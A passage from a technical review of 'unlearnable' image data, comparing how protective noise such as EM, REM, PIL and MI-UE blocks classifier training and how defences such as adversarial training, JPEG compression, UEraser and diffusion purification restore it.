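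The account also has to explain why a network would learn the noise rather than the picture. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) give the usual reason in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*: networks learn simple signals quickly and may learn complex ones only after extracting useful content. The paper cites the group's earlier finding that poisons do more harm when a network learns them faster.

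Liu and colleagues took the idea furthest with Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), which uses no deep network at all. The protector trains a linear classifier $f$ on the clean images, then finds noise $\delta$ for each image that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big),\qquad \lambda=0.9.$$

The cross-entropy term (CE) makes the noise alone predict the label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the classifier's prediction for $x-\delta$ is from giving every class the same probability. The protector releases $x-\delta$. The linear classifier can hardly tell this image's class, but the image still carries a strong linear signal.

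PIL takes 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 28 minutes for EM and 15 hours for REM. It reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% and a DenseNet-121's from 93.51% to 17.70%, so linear noise is evidently enough to block standard training.

### Linear noise under adversarial training

Liu and colleagues also ran adversarial training on PIL and several other noises. The table includes PIL, REM, the synthetic patches of Yu and colleagues, and autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can't separate. PIL and REM have a poison budget of 8/255, while the patches and autoregressive noise have a budget of 1 in the Euclidean norm.

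| Training budget | Clean reference (%) | PIL (%) | Synthetic patches (%) | Autoregressive (%) | REM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31 | 78.15 | 69.65 | 71.07 | 29.01 |
| 4/255 | 86.41 | 83.36 | 84.70 | 73.11 | 42.84 |
| 8/255 | 80.59 | 79.25 | 79.79 | 71.72 | 82.67 |
| 16/255 | 60.15 | 58.23 | 59.65 | 64.29 | 62.88 |

Liu and colleagues consider it a practical victory that adversarial training is slow and doesn't fully recover accuracy. But adversarial training undoes most of PIL's damage when the training budget is only a quarter of the poison budget.

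A linear shortcut doesn't easily explain that result. In the two-class linear example, a training budget of 2/255 cancels only a quarter of the effect that noise of 8/255 has on the margin. A network that relied on such a signal should still fail, yet this one keeps 88% of its reference accuracy. Either adversarial training makes the network stop using a signal that is still there, or the perturbation search and random crops together weaken the signal more than the linear calculation predicts.

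### Noise that no linear classifier can read

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built their noise from a rule about neighbouring pixels. Each class has its own set of eight coefficients for each colour channel. The protector fills the first two rows and columns with random values, then slides a 3-by-3 window across the image and computes each new value from the eight others in the window:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

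Finally, the protector crops off the random border and scales the noise to the budget. The protector uses the same rule for every image in a class but starts from different random values each time, so the patterns differ.

A small filter can detect the rule. It multiplies the eight neighbours by their coefficients and subtracts the ninth value, which gives zero everywhere on noise from its own class (Lemma 3.1). Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used such filters to set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and the network classifies the noise perfectly.

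A linear classifier cannot do this. The starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, and flipping their signs flips the sign of the whole pattern, so $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely within a class. The score $w\cdot\delta$ has opposite signs for the two, so with two classes and no constant term, a linear classifier is right exactly half the time, whatever its weights.

The noise still works, leaving a ResNet-18 at 11.75% accuracy and a vision transformer at 19.66%. Halving the budget raises the ResNet-18's accuracy only to 14.28%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues later confirmed that a linear model fits the noise alone less well (42.09%) than clean photographs (47.99%).

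Autoregressive noise also resists adversarial training better than random class-wise noise, which is perfectly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured both budgets in the Euclidean norm and set the poison budget to 1. At a training budget of 0.25, accuracy was 57.08% with autoregressive noise and 84.17% with random class-wise noise, against a clean reference of 84.75%. At a training budget of 0.5, both accuracies were within about a percentage point of the reference.

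Papers report conflicting results for this noise at larger adversarial-training budgets. At 8/255, Liu and colleagues measured a loss of 8.87 points, while Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured 0.56. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, by the group that invented the noise, reports a loss of 3.07 points at the same budget. There is stronger evidence that the noise resists small budgets, although Zhu, Miao and colleagues found no resistance at 2/255.

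### Separable noise that the network ignores

Autoregressive noise is still a shortcut in a broader sense, because a small convolutional network can detect it. REM is harder to explain as any kind of shortcut.

Liu and colleagues added noise from the training set to randomly chosen clean test images and checked whether the trained network predicted the class the noise came from. A network that has learned to classify by the noise should predict that class whatever the image shows. The networks did so 99.52% of the time when trained on autoregressive noise, 96.36% on PIL, 88.49% on NTGA and 17.97% on REM.

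Yet Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that a linear classifier could fit 92.97% of REM noise. A ResNet-18 trained on REM images doesn't use the noise by itself, perhaps because it responds to the noise only in combination with the picture it was made for. Of the noises in the table above, REM also best withstands adversarial training at 2/255 and 4/255, so the rules about separability fit worst for the noise that protectors most need a rule for.

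*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* supports the same conclusion with an intervention. It trained a linear model on the poisoned images, removed the ten directions in pixel space that the model relied on, and trained a ResNet-18 on what remained. Accuracy rose from 10.03% to 90.37% for random class-wise noise, but it stayed at about 13% for autoregressive noise and 26% for REM. The test is imperfect because a linear model trained on whole images may not find all of the noise.

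### What the networks still learn

If a shortcut lets the network avoid learning from the picture, its internal features should be useless for clean images. The same paper tested this by freezing the features of a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data and training a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Random, untrained features give 35.97% accuracy in this test.

| Noise in the training data | Best accuracy with a new last layer (%) |
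|---|---|
| Adversarial-example poison | 69.99 |
| Random, class-wise | 66.79 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73 |
| NTGA | 57.12 |
| REM | 41.02 |
| EM, sample-wise | 39.56 |
| EM, class-wise | 34.09 |

The features a network learns from EM and REM are hardly better than those of an untrained network, while the features it learns from adversarial-example poisons are much better. The noises therefore affect a network differently even when its final accuracy is similarly low. Adversarial-example poisons contain real features of other classes, and the features learned from them kept improving throughout training.

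With autoregressive and random class-wise noise, accuracy on clean images peaked early and then fell to chance. The network first learned something useful from the pictures, then lost it as it learned the noise. This complicates the idea that networks learn the simplest signal first, since the network should then have learned the noise from the start.

The paper presents these results as a threat to privacy, and they do show that a model with low accuracy can hold information about the protected images. They are less useful to someone training a model, because the figures come from the best point in training and because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 81.01% accuracy from a ResNet-18 trained only on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, which is also 5,000 images.

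### Linear models suffer least

Zhu, Miao and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that if the noise worked as a linear shortcut, it should ruin linear models too. But linear models trained on data with one of four kinds of noise had 32.09% to 36.60% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while a ResNet-18 trained on the same data had 9.95% to 24.17%.

A linear model reaches only 39.13% accuracy when trained on clean data, so the noise lowers its accuracy by between 2.5 and 7 points, and the ResNet-18's by at least 70. The difference between these drops is better evidence than the 30% figure, which seems high only compared with random guessing.

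Even so, the result doesn't rule out linear shortcuts in deep networks. A linear model's score for an image $x$ with added noise $\delta$ is $w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$. On a clean image only $w\cdot x$ remains, so the model can use the shortcut in training and still learn something from the images themselves. This separation isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because its later layers receive only the features that earlier layers pass on. The linear models also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which may have made the shortcut less effective.

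### Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose that unlearnable data works by weakening the link between the features $Z$ that a trained network computes from a clean image and the features $Z'$ it computes from the noisy version. They measure the link by mutual information,

$$I(Z,Z')=\int p(z,z')\,\ln\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\,dz\,dz',$$

which is zero when knowing one tells nothing about the other.

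Mutual information is hard to estimate for lists of hundreds of numbers, so Zhu, Miao and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimated the information for each pair of projections from a histogram with 100 bins, and averaged the results. They repeated the estimate with a kernel density estimator, a nearest-neighbour estimator and a neural network. The values differed, but more damaging noises still tended to have lower mutual information.

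On clean CIFAR-10, the histogram estimate for a ResNet-18 is 0.712. It falls to 0.640 with EM and 0.497 with MI-UE. Across the tested noises, the fall in information has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. Linear separability has a rank correlation with the loss of accuracy of 0.03 when measured on the noise and 0.28 when measured on the noisy images.

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of mutual information. Its correlation of 0.78 covers ten noises, including plain random noise, which ranks last on both measures, while the other two figures cover only the nine designed poisons. For those nine, the published values give a correlation of 0.70 for mutual information. This is still far higher than for separability, though nine noises are a small sample.

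Two further results support the account. First, the losses of information and accuracy both grow with model depth. For EM, the loss of information is 0.037 in a linear model and 0.072 in a ResNet-18. Second, when Zhu, Miao and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information to the EM procedure, the information fell further and accuracy dropped from 24.17% to 15.62%. The second result is better evidence of a cause than the correlations, although the penalty may have changed other properties of the noise.

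### The covariance theorem

The theorem behind MI-UE links information to how tightly each class clusters. Suppose that the poisoned features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance $\Sigma_Y$. The proof then gives

$$I(Z,Z')=\tfrac d2\ln(2\pi e)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_Y\ln\det\Sigma_Y-H(Z'|Z),$$

where $H(Z'|Z)$ is the uncertainty about the poisoned features that remains once the clean ones are known. The published theorem turns this into an upper bound for features that are only close to Gaussian, and prints a plus sign before the last term where the proof has a minus. Zhu, Miao and colleagues treat that term as a constant, so that shrinking the covariance must lower the information.

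However, $H(Z'|Z)$ isn't constant. If a network halves all its features, the covariance term and $H(Z'|Z)$ both fall by $d\ln2$. The two changes cancel, so the information stays the same, as it should, because halving is reversible. Tighter classes lower the information only if the covariance term falls by more than $H(Z'|Z)$ does.

The Gaussian assumption also poorly fits the network in the experiments. The final features of a standard ResNet-18 can't be negative, whereas a Gaussian always gives negative values some probability. The distance between the two distributions is therefore infinite by the theorem's measure. Zhu, Miao and colleagues reply that their method doesn't depend on strict Gaussianity, and MI-UE's results support this. The theorem is best read as the idea that led to the method.

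A companion theorem gives an upper bound for error on clean data, which rises as the information falls. As with the risk bound of Tao and colleagues, a higher upper bound does not mean that the error itself is higher.

### Flat regions of the loss

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, look at the training process instead of the finished model. They argue that a network can't learn from data if changing its weights barely changes the training loss. For each layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, they search for the small change $v$ that moves the loss $\mathcal L$ most, keeping the other layers fixed:

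$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l)=\max_{\|v\|_2\le0.05}\big|\mathcal L(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal L(\theta_l)\big|.$$

A layer counts as learnable if this score, called sharpness-aware learnability, exceeds a threshold set from training on clean data. The "unlearnable distance" of a dataset is the average number of learnable layers during training on it, divided by the number for clean data. A value near zero means the network hardly learns.

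On CIFAR-10 the distance is 0.187 for EM, 0.343 for the synthetic patches and 0.464 for REM. For adversarial-example poisons it is 1.639, although a network trained on them reaches only 29.85% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that these poisons mislead a network without being truly unlearnable. The distinction is reasonable and agrees with the useful features that other researchers found in such networks, but it means the measure doesn't explain low accuracy in general.

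The measure does worse on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All six kinds of noise keep accuracy at 5% or less, yet five have a distance above 1, which would mean that the network learns more readily from them than from clean images.

The paper's most useful evidence is that existing noises did little harm to tasks such as segmentation on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for several tasks. A shortcut to the class label would have this limitation, because it wouldn't help a model predict other kinds of labels.

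### What each account predicts as the training budget grows

If unlearnable data works by being linearly separable, its noise should block adversarial training as long as the poison budget exceeds the training budget by enough to separate the classes. One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) fits this account well. It changes one pixel per image, at the same position throughout a class, and the change isn't limited to 8/255. Its budget therefore far exceeds the training budget, and *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports only 11.77% accuracy after adversarial training at 8/255. Removing the linear directions raised accuracy to 87.94%, so the shortcut was linear. The account does badly for poisons limited to 8/255. Adversarial training at 2/255 defeats TUE and most of PIL, while MI-UE still harms learning when the poison and training budgets are equal, even though no noise can then separate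 the adversarial training set.

A broader explanation, that the poison acts as a shortcut and can be any rule a small network can learn, also covers autoregressive noise. It predicts that a model can learn from the data again once the adversarial-training perturbations are large enough to disguise the rule. But the required budget can't be predicted in advance, because it depends on the rule.

The mutual-information account predicts that the lost information returns when accuracy recovers. Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured mutual information and accuracy under standard training and under adversarial training at 8/255, comparing each result with clean data under the same training.

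| Noise | Accuracy lost, standard (points) | Information lost, standard | Accuracy lost, adversarial (points) | Information lost, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.038 | 0.03 | 0.052 |
| EM | 70.28 | 0.072 | 0.53 | 0.073 |
| REM | 71.51 | 0.083 | −0.79 | 0.064 |
| Autoregressive | 77.04 | 0.150 | 0.56 | 0.066 |
| Adversarial-example | 83.24 | 0.125 | 2.40 | 0.069 |
| MI-UE | 84.50 | 0.215 | 14.54 | 0.092 |

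MI-UE stands out in both settings, as the account predicts, and most of the other noises cause less information loss under adversarial training. EM contradicts the account because it causes the same information loss in both settings, yet its accuracy loss falls from 70 points to half a point under adversarial training. So no fixed loss of information can mark the point at which noise blocks learning. Across all ten noises, the rank correlation falls to about 0.26 under adversarial training, though most of the accuracy losses there are too small to rank reliably.

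If the loss-landscape account is right, the unlearnable distance should rise when adversarial training restores learning. Adversarial training instead lowered it from 0.187 to 0.120 for EM and raised it to 2.151 for clean data, widening the gap between them. The EM result is the opposite of what the account predicts, unless Ye and colleagues used a training budget too small to restore accuracy.

None of these accounts yields a budget threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, though the surplus rule at least gives a number.

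One experiment could distinguish between the accounts. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's tests without augmentation, accuracy on EM jumped between training budgets of 3/255 and 4/255, so whatever causes the failure should change sharply there. A researcher could train at several budgets in that range and measure how well a linear model separates the images after the trainer's perturbations, whether the network still recognises the noise on other pictures, how much information it has lost relative to random noise, and how many layers count as learnable. If the network stopped recognising the noise while a linear model could still separate the images, the cause would be a shortcut, but separability would be the wrong test for it. Repeating the measurements with REM, whose noise the network doesn't recognise on other pictures even under standard training, would show whether one account can explain both EM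 and REM.

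## The case that other defences restore learning whatever the budgets

The budget rules all assume that the trainer responds to the noise with adversarial training. A trainer can also compress the images, distort them or rebuild them with a generative model, and none of these changes has to stay within 8/255 of the released image. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) applied simple compression to 12 kinds of noise and brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back to 81.73% on average. It argued that researchers should stop believing that no practical countermeasure exists. If such defences work on any noise too faint to notice, whether a model can learn hardly depends on how $\varepsilon_p$ compares with $\varepsilon_a$.

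### Compression and greyscale

According to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), JPEG converts an image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, shrinks the colour channels, and expresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 frequencies. It then divides the strength of each frequency by a fixed step and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

JPEG's rounding removes most faint, fine noise but not a uniform shift in brightness. At quality 10 on the usual 100-point scale, the standard rounding steps for brightness run from 50 to 255. If every brightness value in a block moves up or down by 8 at random, each of the 64 frequencies typically changes by about 8, which seldom affects the rounded result. If the protector instead raises all 64 values by 8, only the lowest frequency changes. It changes by 64 and its step is 80, so the rounded result changes about four times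 in five.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) observed the effect of JPEG compression on poisons aimed at image generators. The noise values formed two clusters before compression, but after compression at quality 25 they formed a single bell-shaped cluster, much like random error.

Greyscale conversion merges the three colour values of each pixel, which cancels noise that depends on differences between them. Its success varies more than JPEG's. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, greyscale raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on EM from 18.26% to 89.09%, while JPEG raised it to 78.91%. On adversarial-example poisons, accuracy was 20.99% with greyscale and 81.32% with JPEG. A trainer needs some clean test images to choose between them.

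### Distortions chosen to raise the loss

Adversarial training looks for the worst point in a small ball around each image. UEraser, the method of *Learning the Unlearnable* (2023), looks for the worst of several ordinary distortions instead:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(T_k(x_i')),\,y_i\big).$$

Each $T_k$ is a random combination of three operations. One varies brightness and contrast in cloud-like patterns, another swaps the colour channels, and the third applies a random standard augmentation. The trainer makes $K$ distorted copies of an image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. A network that relies on the noise has a high loss on copies where the distortion has broken the noise, so the trainer tends to pick those copies.

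Dang and colleagues wanted to search a larger set of operations without random draws. They first train a ResNet-18 on the protected images, so that it depends on the noise, and then freeze it. Next, they use gradient ascent to learn which of up to 18 operations raise its loss most, while penalising changes that alter the images too much. Finally, they train a new network on the distorted images.

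On EM, the learned distortions gave 80.00% accuracy, random draws from the same operations gave 77.29%, and UEraser's three hand-picked operations gave 83.88%. Distortions learned on EM transferred badly to autoregressive noise, where they gave 22.10% accuracy and UEraser gave 89.36%. Learning them separately for NTGA raised accuracy on that noise from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%. Using gradients to learn the distortions therefore helped when they were learned on the same noise they were used against, but UEraser did better on all six kinds of noise.

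### Removing the noise with a linear model

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* tested the shortcut account by removing the ten directions that a linear model relied on. A trainer can use the same step, called orthogonal projection, as a defence. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the trainer replaces each image $x'$ with

$$x'-QQ^\top x'.$$

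This removes only ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Ten directions can contain all of the class-wise noise, but any sample-wise noise outside them stays in the images.

### Rebuilding the images

AVATAR uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. The trainer adds a lot of Gaussian noise to each protected image, and the diffusion model then removes it, ideally along with the protector's noise.

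The diffusion model removes the protector's pattern because it has learned what clean images look like and rebuilds the picture without the pattern. The Gaussian noise alone does not erase it. A pattern that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean norm of 1.74 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. After the trainer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a detector that had the exact pattern would still find it, at about seven standard deviations.

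*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) points out that AVATAR needs the unprotected originals to train its diffusion model. A trainer who has the originals doesn't need the protected copies. The paper's own method, which turns protected images into "learnable examples", also uses a diffusion model but doesn't need the originals.

D-VAE, from 2024, uses a variational autoencoder, which turns each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The code can hold only limited information, so the network has to leave something out. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, describe this as separating the noise from the image without learning from clean examples. They also note that generative defences generally need complex networks and a lot of additional data.

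### Strong augmentation with noise from a small network

Zhu, Yu and Gao found that even very simple networks can fit unlearnable data, and they used this to design a defence that needs less compute. They adversarially train a two-layer network on the released images and use PGD to add noise that makes the images hard for this network to classify. They then train a deep network on the noisy images with strong augmentation, including random resizing, colour changes and greyscale. Generating the noise with the two-layer network is more than three times as fast as with a ResNet-18.

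The defence needs both added noise and augmentation to reach its highest accuracy on EM. Noise alone gave 10.72%, augmentation alone 75.62%, and the two together 88.01%. The combination reached 79.28% on REM but only 61.19% on adversarial-example poisons, where compression reached 84.36%.

### The defences side by side

Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested most of these defences on the same poisons, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives their best accuracy from adversarial training across budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. All figures are percentages.

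| Noise | Compression | UEraser | Projection | AVATAR | D-VAE | Learnable examples | Adversarial training, best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.71 | 93.28 | 88.82 | 89.15 | 93.29 | 92.32 | 91.95 |
| EM | 82.78 | 91.41 | 71.70 | 86.62 | 91.42 | 90.93 | 85.42 |
| NTGA | 80.84 | 93.39 | 78.14 | 85.13 | 89.21 | 87.31 | 88.36 |
| Autoregressive | 82.79 | 93.32 | 84.69 | 88.38 | 91.11 | 89.75 | 92.45 |
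| REM | 82.59 | 69.63 | 29.61 | 86.28 | 86.38 | 90.14 | 85.99 |
| SEM | 81.86 | 70.53 | 23.72 | 87.30 | 88.55 | 88.25 | 86.82 |
| GUE | 83.10 | 85.39 | 86.96 | 86.63 | 90.58 | 84.83 | 86.54 |
| TUE | 82.61 | 92.60 | 85.28 | 88.72 | 91.49 | 85.12 | 91.70 |
| MI-UE | 81.35 | 67.14 | 19.29 | 86.18 | 84.86 | 84.30 | 70.56 |

For every poison, at least one other defence beats the best result from adversarial training. The difference is largest for MI-UE, the noise that best withstands adversarial training, where AVATAR does almost 16 points better. A protector who chooses MI-UE over EM lowers the trainer's best result only from 91.42% to 86.18%.

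Compression restores learning from all eight poisons by the three-point standard, and AVATAR from all but NTGA. But both also reduce accuracy on clean images. Standard training on clean data gives 94.45%, and compression lowers that by nearly 12 points, more than adversarial training at 8/255 does. Milder compression, at JPEG quality 30, reduces clean accuracy less, to 88.17%, and gives 85.24% on REM and 84.99% on MI-UE.

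Some figures depend on how the researchers trained the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got 22.79% from UEraser on SEP, a noise built from several saved stages of one source model's training, while Dang and colleagues got 89.74%. UEraser needs long training, and the first group trained for 80 passes through the data while the second trained for 200. The 84.69% for projection on autoregressive noise is harder to explain, because three other papers report between 13% and 30%.

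Compression did less well on larger images. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on JPEG-compressed REM images reached 24.23% accuracy, compared with 56.53% for random class-wise noise, which seems to do little harm there. REM may survive because larger images have room for noise patterns wider than an 8-pixel block, which JPEG treats as low frequencies. UEraser reached 51.64% on the same REM images, so the two defences' ranking on CIFAR-10 doesn't hold here.

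### Why noise built for adversarial training defeats some defences

UEraser and projection do worst on REM, SEM and MI-UE. For each image, UEraser trains on the distorted copy with the highest loss. The protector made REM and SEM to keep the loss low under random crops and small perturbations, so UEraser finds fewer copies on which the noise fails. Projection's linear model labels only about four fifths of the REM images correctly, so its ten directions can't contain all of the noise, and projection fails.

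Neither explanation applies to MI-UE. The protector doesn't train the noise to withstand distortions or adversarial perturbations, and a linear model labels 99.91% of the images correctly. Yet accuracy after projection is only 19.29%. The noise must contain patterns outside the ten directions, and a network can evidently learn from those just as well. A linear model may therefore not be enough to clean the data, even when the data are linearly separable.

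Compression and purification discard faint detail whether or not a network could learn from it. They don't use the classification loss or a linear model to find the noise, so resistance to adversarial training offers little protection against them.

### Detecting the noise

All these defences lower accuracy on clean images, so it helps to check whether the data contain noise before using one. Testing on images held out from the released data won't reveal the noise, because those images contain the same noise.

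Zhu, Yu and Gao propose training a very simple model on the dataset and flagging the data as poisoned if the model labels more than 70% of the training images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a linear model's accuracy is 46.53% on clean data and 78.49% on REM, while a two-layer network's is 57.33% and 99.41%. On CIFAR-100, the linear model misses REM because it reaches only 40.25%, but the two-layer network reaches between 83% and 90% on the six main poisons and so catches them all.

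Across three image collections, the two-layer test missed one poisoned dataset at this threshold and the linear test missed six. Neither flagged any of the three clean datasets. With the threshold lowered to 50%, the two-layer test caught every poisoned dataset but also flagged clean CIFAR-10.

Three clean datasets are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and none of them is easy to classify. A linear model correctly labels about nine in ten clean handwritten digits, so the test would wrongly flag them as poisoned. To interpret the test, the trainer has to know roughly how well a simple model should do on clean data of the same kind.

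A second test adds 0.5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, before training a ResNet-18. The trainer then measures accuracy on held-out released images without the shift. Accuracy drops to 42.12% with clean CIFAR-10, because the network no longer recognises the pictures, but stays at 100% with EM, because it still recognises the noise. A version that subtracts 0.5 still flagged all five poisons tested when they covered 60% of the dataset. At 20% coverage, it barely flagged sample-wise EM and missed the other four.

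Detection lets the trainer skip the defence when the data are clean. It also helps a trainer who wants a robust model. Zhu, Yu and Gao report that their tests catch hypocritical noise, which the trainer would otherwise miss because it raises clean accuracy. EntF might be harder to detect with a simple model, since it makes the classes overlap and adds no obvious pattern for the model to fit.

### Noise spread across all frequencies

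Protectors have responded by designing noise to counter these defences. Zhang and colleagues list ARMOR as noise built to withstand data augmentation. They class it as resistant to transformations, which they treat separately from resistance to purification.

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, went further while keeping the noise within 8/255. They argue that most noise depends on high frequencies, which a low-pass filter removes. Filtering raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on TUE from 10.03% to 52.16%, but on EM only from 16.42% to 23.56%. They therefore train their generator with a random band of frequencies missing at every step, so that the remaining bands must block learning by themselves. Other loss terms spread the noise across the spectrum and make the low and high frequencies work together. Without the random masking, accuracy after filtering rose from 10.13% to 57.35%.

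FUSE held accuracy to 12.23% under D-VAE, 10.50% under projection and 25.07% under the defence of Zhu, Yu and Gao. JPEG combined with a low-pass filter gave 31.60% at quality 30 and 54.56% at quality 10, where clean images gave 82.24%. These results contradict the claim that existing defences work on any noise within 8/255. The comparison did not include AVATAR, the defence with the best worst-case result in the table of defences.

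The result for adversarial training is harder to accept. Accuracy was 10.80% after training on FUSE and 84.99% after training on clean images, and the clean figure is typical of training at 8/255. If the poison and training budgets were equal, Tao and colleagues' inequality implies that a network that misclassifies nearly nine tenths of the original images must also misclassify at least that share of the released ones under worst-case perturbations. Adversarial training would have failed to fit even its own training set. A smaller training budget, a weak search for perturbations or noise that exceeds its stated limit would each explain the 10.80%.

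### Noise outside a small norm ball

Other protection methods drop the limit on how much each pixel can change. CUDA, from 2023, blurs the images of each class with a slightly different filter. Deep hiding uses a neural network to embed a second, meaningful picture in each image. DUNE, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, combines ordinary noise of 8/255 with a shift of the colour levels for each class. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel by any amount.

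Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested all four on CIFAR-10. "Diffusion" in the table is ECLIPSE, a purifier similar to AVATAR. COIN applies random spatial transformations to counter filter-based noise such as CUDA. The table includes REM for comparison, and all figures are percentages.

| Noise | No defence | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG | Projection | Diffusion | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
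| REM | 25.81 | 59.12 | 66.16 | 80.99 | 30.18 | 82.05 | 32.07 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 25.32 | 40.28 | 27.33 | 80.87 | 88.98 | 61.47 | 79.09 |
| Deep hiding | 10.28 | 49.37 | 14.03 | 81.19 | 82.67 | 87.22 | 24.49 |
| CUDA | 25.48 | 49.32 | 22.89 | 43.31 | 28.66 | 34.18 | 72.02 |
| DUNE | 13.26 | 24.96 | 10.18 | 28.88 | 12.81 | 57.49 | 19.21 |

All four resist adversarial training better than REM does here, but that is weak evidence of how they fare against the other defences. JPEG and projection both defeat deep hiding and One-Pixel Shortcut. CUDA and DUNE hold up better, probably because blur and colour shifts are broad changes that survive when a defence removes fine detail. DUNE's two parts also compensate for each other's weaknesses. JPEG brings accuracy to 80.65% on the pixel noise alone but only 31.93% on the colour shift alone, while greyscale gives 9.82% on the pixel noise and 64.44%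 on the colour shift.

Wang, Ni and colleagues shape the noise so that the early layers of a network process it like real image content, mainly so that it works against pretrained networks. Their general definition of unlearnable data still limits the noise by a norm, so the method is new in what the noise resembles, not necessarily in its size.

### What the poison budget no longer measures

A filter shows why $\varepsilon_p$ stops being informative. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel value with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the row. This changes nothing in an even patch of sky, but at a sharp edge between 0 and 255 it raises the value on the dark side to 85. The maximum norm of the change is therefore 85/255, more than ten times the usual budget, though a person sees only a slightly blurred picture.

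Tao and colleagues' theorem still holds for such data, but the trainer would need a budget of 85/255 to apply it. In the ADVIN experiments, adversarial training at 32/255 already reduced accuracy on clean images to 34.50%, so the guarantee is of no use. The rules about separability don't help either, because they are for noise added to the image as a pattern, and a filter's effect depends on the image.

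The budget also no longer indicates how visible a change is. Raising every value by 8 makes an image slightly brighter, and randomly raising or lowering each value by 8 makes it grainy, but both changes have a maximum norm of 8/255. Wang, Zhang and colleagues limit their colour shift with three other scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio depends only on the average squared change, so it is about 30 decibels in both cases. The second score compares local structure and the third compares features computed by a neural network, so both can distinguish brightening from grain.

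Without a shared measure, it isn't clear how much of CUDA's or DUNE's resistance comes from better design and how much from a more noticeable change. A fair comparison would use noises that people rate as equally hard to see in the images.

### Tests against opponents who know the method

Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers still test most protections mainly against opponents who don't adapt, or adapt only weakly. Tests of the defences have a similar gap, but two papers did consider protectors who adapt. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested stronger poisons designed to withstand compression and found that they fell short, and *Learning the Unlearnable* reports that UEraser also withstands adaptive protectors. FUSE does much better against compression than those early attempts, so the failure of an adaptive poison in 2023 was weak evidence that later ones would fail too.

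Dang and colleagues argue that their defence should resist an informed protector, but they don't test it. If the protector makes noise that survives greyscale, for example, greyscale no longer raises the loss, and the defence's search shifts to operations that do. This argument holds for a protector who prepares for a few operations, but it is weaker for one who trains the noise against random combinations of all 18, as REM's protector does with crops. Dang and colleagues also observe that a protector can easily prepare for a short, fixed list of operations such as greyscale, JPEG and reduced colour depth.

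A trainer who knows how the protection works has the advantage of moving last. COIN raised accuracy on CUDA to 72.02%, while no other defence in the table reached 50%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested DUNE against such trainers. Random colour shifts with random pixel noise left accuracy below 30%, but normalising each colour channel of every image, which removes most of a uniform shift, and then applying JPEG raised it from 28.88% to 67.97%. The same treatment gave 80.91% on REM, so DUNE kept some effect, perhaps because values cut off at 0 or 255 still carry traces of the shift. A protector who learns of this can design a less regular colour change for new images, but can't add it to those already released.

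## What can be guaranteed and what holds outside the benchmark

Protectors can't change images after releasing them, so they would like a guarantee that also covers future countermeasures. No guarantee can cover every trainer, because a trainer could ignore the protected images and use a good model trained on other data, which the noise can't affect. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume limits on what the trainer does, and its value depends on whether real trainers stay within those limits.

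### A certificate for random copies of a model

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, restrict the trainer's final weights because a poisoned network recovers easily. They took a ResNet-18 that had about 10% accuracy after training on error-minimising noise (EM) and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy rose to nearly 80%, although they let the weights move only slightly.

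To compute the certificate, the protector trains a surrogate model with weights $\hat\theta$ on the noisy images. The protector then makes 1,000 copies of it, adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of each copy, and measures each copy's accuracy $A(\hat\theta+\epsilon)$ on clean test images. The accuracy that 90% of the copies don't exceed is a bound for copies centred on the surrogate. To cover copies centred on any point within a Euclidean distance $\eta$ of it, the protector reads off a higher quantile. With $q=0.9$, this is

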